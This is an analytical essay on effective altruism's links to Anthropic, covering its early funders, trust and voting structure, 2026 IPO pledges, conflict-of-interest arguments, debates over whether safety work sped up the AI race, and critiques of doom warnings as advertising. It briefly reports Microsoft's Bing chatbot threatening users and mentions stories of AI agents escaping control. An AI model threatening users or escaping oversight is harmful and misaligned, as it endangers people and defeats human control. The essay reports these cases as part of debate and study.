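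These directors formally had complete control of OpenAI, since a non-profit board answered to no shareholders, but the staff and Microsoft could leave and take most of what made the company valuable.

### Anthropic's first investors and staff

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, raised their first money largely from donors who worried about AI. Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Moskovitz joined it. Anthropic announced only the total, not how much each investor put in. In April 2022 it announced another $580 million, of which about $500 million came from the crypto exchange FTX. That was roughly 70% of the $704 million raised in the two rounds.

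FTX's stake in Anthropic came to about 8%. The bankrupt exchange's estate sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion in total. Roughly two-thirds of the shares went for a reported $884 million, and the rest for about $450 million a few months later. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's profile of the company, mistakenly gives the first figure as the price of the whole stake. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors, not to charity. An undiluted 8% of Anthropic would have been worth $120 billion at its 2026 flotation. Later share issues would have shrunk the stake, but even a third of that sum is about 30 times what the estate received.

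FTX's shares gave it little say in Anthropic. Amodei has said that the company gave Bankman-Fried non-voting stock and kept him off the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so those first two rounds now make up only half of one percent of its funding. They mattered because Anthropic had no product to sell at the time. Whether it could have raised the money elsewhere is relevant to the separate dispute over whether effective altruists sped up AI.

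Personal ties have lasted longer than the financial ones. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in 2017 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written an influential report on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, joined later that year. Askell used to be married to MacAskill. Scribner cites a Time investigation that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. These examples don't show how many of the company's 5,300 employees have such ties, and its staff presumably resembles the founding circle less each year.

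80,000 Hours encouraged people in the movement to work at AI companies. In 2018 it published a guide to becoming a machine-learning engineer in AI safety by Catherine Olsson, then at Google, and Daniel Ziegler, then at OpenAI. Olsson later joined Anthropic. By late 2022, as Gebru complained in *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety*, the top two careers 80,000 Hours recommended were technical safety research and AI governance. Many of the technical jobs were at AI companies, and 80,000 Hours advertised them on its job board.

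The advice became more guarded as relations with OpenAI soured. In 2024, after a series of safety researchers had resigned from the company, a LessWrong user called on 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs. 80,000 Hours kept listing safety and security posts there but became stricter about other roles. Its guide to working at leading AI companies calls the choice "complicated" and says that such a job may be the most useful thing some people can do, but that other roles, especially those that mainly make models more powerful, could be very harmful. Because this advice stops short of a boycott, people who think the companies should not exist will still find it too friendly.

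### Who controls Anthropic

Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, was one of Anthropic's four directors during the company's first few years, until 2024. In 2023, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

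Effective altruists could have been in a position to run Anthropic only through its trust, if at all. All five original trustees had some connection to effective altruism. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had supported. Zachary Robinson was about to become head of CEA, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a research institute to which Open Philanthropy gave large grants.

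They don't seem to have used it that way. Matheny and Christiano left within a year, and later trustees included Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The trust chose the software executive Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as directors. Mowshowitz, who wants the trustees to focus on catastrophic risk, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

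Anthropic's co-founders also hold power that rivals the trust's. When Anthropic went public, it issued a single special share to a company that the seven of them own. That share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees got their own class of stock, with votes on certain limited questions. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay.

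Seven people hold most of the control over Anthropic, and ordinary investors have far less. Moskovitz and Tuna could not direct the company through their stake, and neither could a charity that received donated shares. The claim that effective altruists control Anthropic therefore depends on whether those seven people are effective altruists.

### What the denials are worth

Anthropic's two best-known founders say they aren't effective altruists. In a 2023 podcast Dario Amodei said he didn't consider himself one, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term".

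Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds this laughable, and has some good evidence, much of it from a New York Times investigation. Dario Amodei took an interest in GiveWell from 2008. In 2010 he wrote a post for its blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated children. He leaned at first towards the tuberculosis group, because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, but later changed his mind. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism". Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charities do the most good. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a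 charitable windfall*, tells that story as the origin of their friendship.

The label can be about self-description, funding, employment or shared views, and the denials hold up better on some of these than on others. They are accurate today as self-description, since only the Amodeis can decide what to call themselves. But the wedding website shows that Daniela Amodei was once happy to be associated with the term, and her claim to be no expert is hard to believe because she married a co-founder of GiveWell. Anthropic did take money from the movement's donors, but as investment rather than grants. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, which is a weaker tie than having worked there, while Karnofsky and Robinson clearly have employment ties to the movement. The evidence against the denials is strongest on shared views. Dario Amodei compares how bad different deaths are before donating, fears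 an AI catastrophe and has promised to give away most of his fortune, all of which suggests that he thinks a lot like an effective altruist.

Dropping the effective altruist label is weak evidence that someone has dropped the beliefs. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a member of the movement describes former colleagues who think its ideas served their purpose by pointing them towards AI. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, whose title borrows the OpenAI board's phrase about Altman, objects to the impression that Anthropic has little to do with the movement. The objection is fair, because the denials are accurate about the label but misleading about the company's origins. That doesn't show that Anthropic takes orders from the movement, and nothing in its voting structure would let anyone give such orders.

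### The stock offering

The most important tie may be one that Anthropic's stock market listing has only begun to create. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft of its filing to the American securities regulator. It filed publicly on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic sold a further $26 billion of stock privately, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (2026).

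Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in its IPO and closed the first day at $97.17, even as the market fell (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They dropped 13% on the second day, to about $84.50, and so had lost most of the gain by the weekend. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion.

Four separate promises could turn part of that into donations.

| Source | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
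|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the offer price | The seven co-founders |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Employees |
| Company match for employees' gifts | $53 billion | Mostly employees, through the gifts they make |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at about $95 a share | Anthropic |

Pollard gives the figure for the founders. Faisal relays the others from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which totals $156 billion without the founders' money. The match is so much larger than the pledges because Anthropic promised to give up to three shares for each one its early staff gave. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, points out that other shareholders bear the cost. All of these sums depend on the share price. At $83 a share, the fund's stake would be worth about $70 billion.

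The fund belongs to Anthropic, though critics sometimes treat the whole amount as a windfall for effective altruism. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it will hold 5% of its shares in a wholly owned company, and that the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. Anthropic talks of helping workers displaced by AI and promises that none of the equity will pay for lobbying or political giving. Its own political spending is separate. It chose this form over a registered charity because it wanted flexibility, and the choice also leaves Anthropic in charge.

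The founders' and employees' money is more likely to reach the movement, though nobody knows how much of it will. At least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children, which isn't a typical effective altruist choice. Without the fund, the promises come to $188 billion. If the donors paid out 5% of that a year, and a quarter of the payments went to organisations in or near the movement, those organisations would get about $2.4 billion a year, more than the roughly $2 billion that all such organisations directed in 2025. If only an eighth went there, they would get $1.2 billion, still more than Coefficient Giving directed that year.

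Little of this can happen before 2027. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. However, many cannot sell or donate most of their holdings until spring. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier tycoons, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

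Charities are already planning around the money. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion and said it expected considerably more funding for this kind of work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been arranging for more mobile phones so that more people can receive transfers. A charity that expands this way has a reason to hope that Anthropic's share price holds up, even before anyone at the company gives it money.

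### Does this create a conflict of interest?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should lead the opposition instead. The piece came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

The complaint about closeness to AI companies is separate from the complaint about believing that AI should one day inherit the future, since a person can hold that belief without owning shares, or own many shares and find it appalling. The complaint about closeness is easier to examine. Effective altruists named AI safety as a priority, people who agreed took jobs at AI companies, and some of those people became rich. They now want to give money to the movement's organisations, including some that evaluate and criticise the companies.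 *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post, argues that groups whose research fits with Anthropic's continued existence can expect funding, while those that want the company to slow down, stop or submit to outside authority, such as PauseAI or parts of MIRI, probably can't. Donors don't have to threaten anyone, because the groups that please them grow and after a few years make up most of the field.

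Nobody can check this prediction yet, because most of the money hasn't been donated. The prediction also allows for donors who think their employer needs stronger critics. From 2027, grant records should show whether a significant share of Anthropic wealth goes to groups that want the company to stop.

Critics further left think the problem began long before the offering. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) says that the movement's AI money circulates among a small community of researchers and activists, and that much of the technical safety research it funds also improves the companies' products. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary warns that philanthropy can launder reputations, as when gas companies advertise their work with conservationists. She says even honest attempts to do good can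 go wrong in this way. Neither argument assumes that anyone is corrupt, so both are harder to rebut by pointing to someone's sincerity.

A common reply is that people with a conflict of interest can step aside, as Karnofsky did when he left OpenAI's board. Recusal works well when a single official has a spouse at a company, because a colleague can make the decision, but it works badly when the colleagues also have friends there or when everyone's budget depends on the same shares.

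Divestment goes further, and Moskovitz and Tuna have done a version of it. A spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 the couple transferred their Anthropic stake to a non-profit, which the spokesperson didn't name, so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. That is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of warning about AI to get richer. But the conflict that Williams and the forum post describe remains, because the non-profit still has more to give away when Anthropic thrives. Selling the shares and buying something unrelated would remove that conflict, but the FTX estate's experience suggests that selling can mean forgoing large gains. An effective altruist who sold in 2024 would have given up a fortune that could have gone to charitable work such as buying bed nets.

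The best reply is that people close to the movement have repeatedly acted against an AI company's interests, and sometimes against their own. Toner and McCauley voted to remove the chief executive of OpenAI, then the world's most valuable AI start-up, and lost their board seats. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter asking for a pause that would have covered Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at a research group in the movement before joining OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, but OpenAI later dropped the threat and he kept them.

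Coxon may be another case. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) portrays Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as a media operation by a network Coxon had belonged to for years. Goertzel also repeats the report that Coxon left two months before receiving any equity. If both claims are right, they weaken the conflict-of-interest charge, because a member of the network gave up a great deal of money to attack the company that was about to pay that money.

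These cases disprove the crude version of the charge, that a stake in a company reliably keeps people silent. They are much weaker evidence of how people usually behave, because public resignations make the news but nothing is recorded when someone softens a report or decides not to apply for a job at PauseAI. Toner, McCauley, Kokotajlo and Coxon had also all left their companies by the time the public heard their reasons, and so had no say in what those companies did next.

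## Did effective altruists speed up the race to build AI?

Some critics accuse the people who feared AI most of helping to start the race to build it. Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who has known the rationalist community for years, made this case in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a January 2025 essay for Palladium. He compares the doomers to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal plants instead. He argues that the doomers told ambitious people that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was achievable and would be supremely powerful, and that some of those people then set out to build it.

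Landau-Taylor says this was easy to foresee. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, why raising awareness of AI risk would help when it might inspire people to build AI faster. He recalls that both knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. The conversation was private, so nobody can check his account. His complaint is that the doomers achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He doesn't claim that they brought disaster closer, because he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon.

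### DeepMind

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded in London in 2010, got early money from the investor Peter Thiel. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, says Hassabis met Thiel through a yearly AI conference that MIRI's Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. Business Insider reports that Hassabis prepared for a year before going to a party at Thiel's house, where he talked to Thiel about how chess players use the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. It says Thiel agreed to a meeting the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

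There is less evidence that the circle gave Hassabis the idea. According to a LessWrong review, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its belief that a single project would be the safest way to build such a system. Landau-Taylor calls Jaan Tallinn a critical early investor too, but Tallinn says his fund missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

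How much the introduction mattered depends on how hard it was to raise money for such a project. Mallaby reports that Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012, partly because the field had become too mainstream for him. But Sam Altman told Bloomberg that it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Both could be right, since neural networks were winning competitions by 2012 while few respectable researchers talked about AGI. If Thiel's impression is more accurate, DeepMind would probably have found other backers before long.

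Effective altruists had almost nothing to do with any of this, since their movement was only about a year old in 2010.

### OpenAI

The case for influence is stronger with OpenAI. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose work helped to shape longtermism, published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a superintelligent AI could escape human control. A commenter on LessWrong's *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Musk and Altman both read it. Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI risk, where Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety. By the end of the year they had founded OpenAI with Altman and others. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have enjoyed giving credit to Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI shut down, but unlike Landau-Taylor, he was there when the decision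 was made.

Emails between OpenAI's founders show how a warning about AI could become a reason to build it. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good if someone did it before Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some sort of non-profit to hold the technology for the world (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and his co-founders wrote that he worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (both quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*).

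Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one team. Mallaby writes that Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, where they heard the company's plans before helping to set up its competitor. Fear of AI made these men unwilling to leave it to somebody else.

Musk also had other motives. He tried to buy DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014 and resented losing it to Google. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he testified that the company had been his idea, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026). He might have started a rival laboratory even if he had never read Bostrom.

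The ideas behind OpenAI came from rationalists, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute. Bostrom was close to effective altruism, but Musk and Altman did not come from the movement. Open Philanthropy's grant came 15 months after OpenAI's launch, so it could not have caused the launch, though it may have helped the young company's reputation.

### GPT-3 and the founders of Anthropic

People with ties to effective altruism mattered more after OpenAI was founded. Landau-Taylor says AI laboratories openly recruited from the movement between 2015, when its leaders invited heads of the laboratories to speak and recruit at its conferences, and 2022, when prominent doomers began to criticise the laboratories in public.

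Dario Amodei, whose connection to the movement is disputed, co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her 2025 book on OpenAI that he wanted a model good enough at language for people to discuss their values with it and correct it. He also argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release, to gain a lead and time to make the model safe. When Microsoft supplied a computer with 10,000 advanced chips, Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. At the time, researchers thought a few dozen chips were a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Altman and Sutskever backed him.

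In January 2020 the team published its "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders co-wrote the paper. Every other laboratory could infer from the laws that spending more would probably produce better models. Hao writes that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and that Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved there from OpenAI, had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling them.

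This is the best evidence that people worried about AI made it arrive sooner, because they did the engineering themselves. But Google researchers invented the transformer, the design underlying these models, and Alec Radford, who built the first GPT, had no particular connection to AI safety. Hao argues that no other company would have spent so much on scaling before ChatGPT showed that it was worthwhile. If she is right, OpenAI made a very large difference, though she credits much of that to Altman's fundraising as well as Amodei's research.

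### What if nobody had founded Anthropic?

Emails, author lists and investment records can establish who met whom and who built what, but not what would have happened otherwise. For example, the effect of founding Anthropic in 2021 depends on what its founders would have done instead, and even a short list of alternatives gives conflicting answers.

| What the founders might have done instead | Number of competitors | Pace of AI progress | Safety research |
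|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at OpenAI | One fewer | Unclear: OpenAI keeps strong researchers but feels less pressure | More at OpenAI, if its leaders go on supporting it |
| Raised ordinary venture capital for a similar company | The same | Similar, or faster if investors want products early | Probably less |
| Left AI development to do outside research or campaign | One fewer | Probably slower | Less access to the best models, but more independent critics |

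Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, defends his part by pointing to the middle row. He thinks the founders could easily have raised the same money elsewhere, and that an investor who shared their concerns may at most have helped them recruit. This is a plausible, if self-interested, defence of an investor. It doesn't defend the founders, because the people who had just built GPT-3 would have been much harder to replace than a rich backer.

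One episode suggests that Anthropic affected the race before it sold anything, even though it was holding back the chatbot it had built by 2022. According to Mallaby, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot. After consumers took to ChatGPT, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and Hassabis told him some months later that "this is wartime". But GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT and would probably have caused a similar shock, so the rumour probably sped up the race by a few months at most.

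Carlsmith publicly weighed Anthropic's harms and benefits when he left Open Philanthropy to join the company in 2025. He counted a more intense race and faster progress among its likely harms. The benefits he listed were things a leading AI company is unusually well placed to do, such as setting an example in testing for danger or sharing evidence of it. He felt worse about a world without Anthropic, so he judged the company good in expectation, though he was "less sure than I'd like to be". His new job gave him a reason to favour the company, but he gave arguments that readers can examine, and his doubts seem about right for a judgement that nobody can test.

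### Bensinger and Alexander

In April 2026, two people who both take the danger of AI seriously argued on X about whether effective altruists were to blame for worsening the race to build it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that effective altruists had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He is usually a little sceptical when someone is blamed for worsening the race, because someone else might have done the same thing. He thought this excuse was weaker for effective altruists, because their combination of traits and views was so unusual that their replacements would have behaved differently. He suspected that a typical scientist in their place would have been more willing to say plainly that AI was frightening, whereas effective altruists chose their words for political effect.

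Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with effective altruists and rationalists, replied that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems" because it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, got Altman and Musk interested in AI and spread excitement about superintelligence through Silicon Valley. MIRI had also said that the technology would destroy the world, but Alexander suggested that investors paid less attention to that part. He thought that if Bensinger's side had got its way, xAI, Meta and OpenAI would now be racing with hardly any serious safety work. This scenario leaves out Google DeepMind, which had safety researchers before Anthropic existed.

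Alexander admitted that a world without Anthropic might have gained a couple of years, but he called them pointless. In his view, the time that counts is between when people recognize the danger and when it arrives, and a delay would push both back equally. Suppose AI alarming enough to make people recognize the danger appears in 2023 and dangerous AI in 2030. If both come two years earlier, people still have seven years to prepare.

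This works only if the pace after the alarm stays the same. If an extra competitor also makes progress 25% faster from then on, the seven years shrink to 5.6. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that when companies replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation, so they have learned less by the time each new level of capability arrives. Alexander has a decent case that losing a year in 2015 did little harm, because there was not much to study then, but his case is weaker for years in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are competing with powerful models.

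Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, rejected both accounts. He called Alexander's attack on MIRI "quite unfair" and most of Bensinger's post a straw man. In his experience, the people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy worried about it openly and in detail, while Anthropic's leaders thought an AI takeover much less likely, so he saw little sense in blaming them as one group. Another participant replied that the groups overlap enormously and that more than half of the movement's safety talent, weighted by ability, now works at Anthropic, though nobody has measured that share.

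Bensinger apologised for failing to distinguish Anthropic's leaders from Open Philanthropy's staff. He explained that his starting position had been mild, as he thought there was about a 55% chance that effective altruism had done more good than harm on AI risk. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

Their central charges are compatible. MIRI's circle had more to do with the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, while people from or near effective altruism had more to do with GPT-3 and Anthropic. If there would have been no OpenAI without the earlier warnings and no GPT-3 without Amodei's team, then both were necessary for what followed, and blaming one doesn't excuse the other. Members of the movement sometimes accept part of the blame. Under a post by Akash on the EA Forum, a former climate activist wrote that, counterfactuals aside, the AI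 safety community "has created the AGI race".

### Does safety research make AI easier to sell?

Safety researchers might have sped up AI even without founding companies or scaling models, because a model that does what people want is a better product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano, Amodei and others introduced in 2017. People choose the better of two answers. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the original model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

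OpenAI tested RLHF on GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The method made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and the final training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 itself. OpenAI concluded that aligning existing models was a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones, at least for its customers' tasks. This piece of safety research clearly had commercial value, but the result doesn't show that RLHF made the model more intelligent. The adjusted model still did worse than plain GPT-3 on a few tests, including translation.

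*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the work. Christiano argues that researchers can't study the harder problems of alignment until they have built the simple solutions and seen how those fail. He also thinks RLHF added little to company profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. In a later footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

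Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano credited the free and simple chat interface, and said people had not noticed how good the models already were. In the comments under the post, they found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano guessed that this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, which would raise the estimate to between three and ten weeks, and he saw some chance that the effect on the race was far larger. All of these numbers are guesses, but the estimates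 for this one product are in weeks, while other critics talk of years.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that became notorious for threatening its users. Habryka cited a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that companies needed the method to make a chatbot they could sell. If the guess was right, this is evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. But Bing's chatbot was a single rushed product, and outsiders had to infer from its behaviour how it was trained. Another comparison comes from OpenAI, which trained one version of GPT-3.5 mainly on examples and the next with RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, and commenters noted that OpenAI may have changed other things as well.

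Another reader argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up AI, if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even when it is inevitable, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer is reasonable, but he can't argue that the inevitability of RLHF reduces its harms without accepting that it reduces its benefits too.

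The problem extends well beyond RLHF. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, closely track general ability and the computing power used in training, though more capable models tended to score worse on sycophancy and on their potential to help build weapons. Companies can use the benchmarks that track ability to present ordinary progress as safety progress. The finding is weaker evidence that safety research causes ordinary progress, since a bigger model may do better on both safety and ability tests without any safety research.

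Successful safety work could speed up AI development more in future than it has so far. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back development, because companies can't make good use of a system they can't control to automate research. Even so, Christiano thinks it unwise to leave models unreliable to slow the industry down. He compares it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

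## Do warnings of AI catastrophe work as advertising for AI companies?

Safety research can make a model easier to sell, and many critics think talk of extinction does the same, because a machine that could outwit humanity also sounds capable of everyday office work. The complaint became common again after Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. Serazio (2026) wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can double as a pitch for AI's extraordinary power. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about escaping AI agents generate press and impress investors. Seymour (2026) went furthest in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, arguing that insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

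### The argument behind the charge

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote an essay about what he called "criti-hype", a term that Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied to AI. Vinsel was complaining about academics and journalists. He thought they took companies' boasts that a product would transform society at face value and warned that it would wreck society, without asking whether it worked. He added in 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that such critics study fashionable new technologies and neglect the ones already hurting people. The term's meaning has since shifted. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for the exaggerated criticism that technology companies make of themselves to sell something.

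Gebru and Torres tried to explain where the belief in all-powerful AI came from. Their 2024 paper uses the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres says in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they needed a short name because people such as Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements. They argue that people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse belong to the same tradition. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of why companies are spending so much money on AGI.

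One of the paper's better arguments is that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can properly test one whose purpose is undefined. A company that promises "safe AGI" is therefore making a promise that customers and regulators can't check. The history of ideas is less useful here. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and it is of very little use in judging whether warnings work as advertising, because a warning that descends from disreputable ideas could still be true, or could be terrible for sales.

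Bender and Hanna made the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Hanna and Bender call AGI a vague term that helps technology leaders avoid accountability while they collect billions from investors and, increasingly, the public. They advise anyone who hears about its "promise or threat" to ask what problems the speaker would like to hide. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues had already suggested how this might work in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), their reply to that year's pause letter. They argued that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," and that describing AI as a mind leads people to trust whatever a chatbot tells them and to blame the machine for harms that its makers caused.

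*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) compares public debate about AI to a magician's misdirection. It argues that while people debate "decoys", such as what AI really is or whether its progress is inevitable, a small network of companies and investors gathers the chips, data centres and political connections that give it lasting power. This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, since well-meaning critics can create a decoy as easily as a publicist can. Talk of extinction belongs to what the paper calls the safety decoy, because it casts AI companies as best placed to prevent the disaster.

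The sincerity of effective altruists doesn't rebut this argument. But the argument is very hard to test, because Vertesi and colleagues think debates about job losses, attempts to consult affected communities and much of the work on biased models also help the industry. If nearly every conversation about AI helps AI companies, it is a weak criticism of effective altruists to say that their warnings do too. For a testable version of the argument to hold, four things must be true: people who hear the warnings come to think AI is more powerful; some of them then buy it or invest in it; the companies gain more from those people than they lose by alarming everyone else; and the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

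### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

The most carefully tested part of the charge is that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them in the United States. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI catastrophe, AI's present dangers or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would be equally dramatic.

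The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This supports the first step of the advertising argument only weakly, because someone can think AI could end civilisation without thinking it can do ordinary office work well. The second experiment asked more relevant questions, about how powerful people thought AI was and how they felt about it, but the article's main text gives no results for them.

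For distraction, the important figures are the changes in how people rated present harms after reading about catastrophe.

| Question about present harms | First measurement | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large would their impact be? (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the number of tests because some results would otherwise look significant by chance. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly significant. The drop of 0.42 just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.051, and it didn't reappear in the larger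 third experiment. A simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.16 points out of ten. The article's title therefore slightly overstates its results, but if extinction headlines do make people care less about present harms, the effect is probably small. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause the everyday harms than the existential ones.

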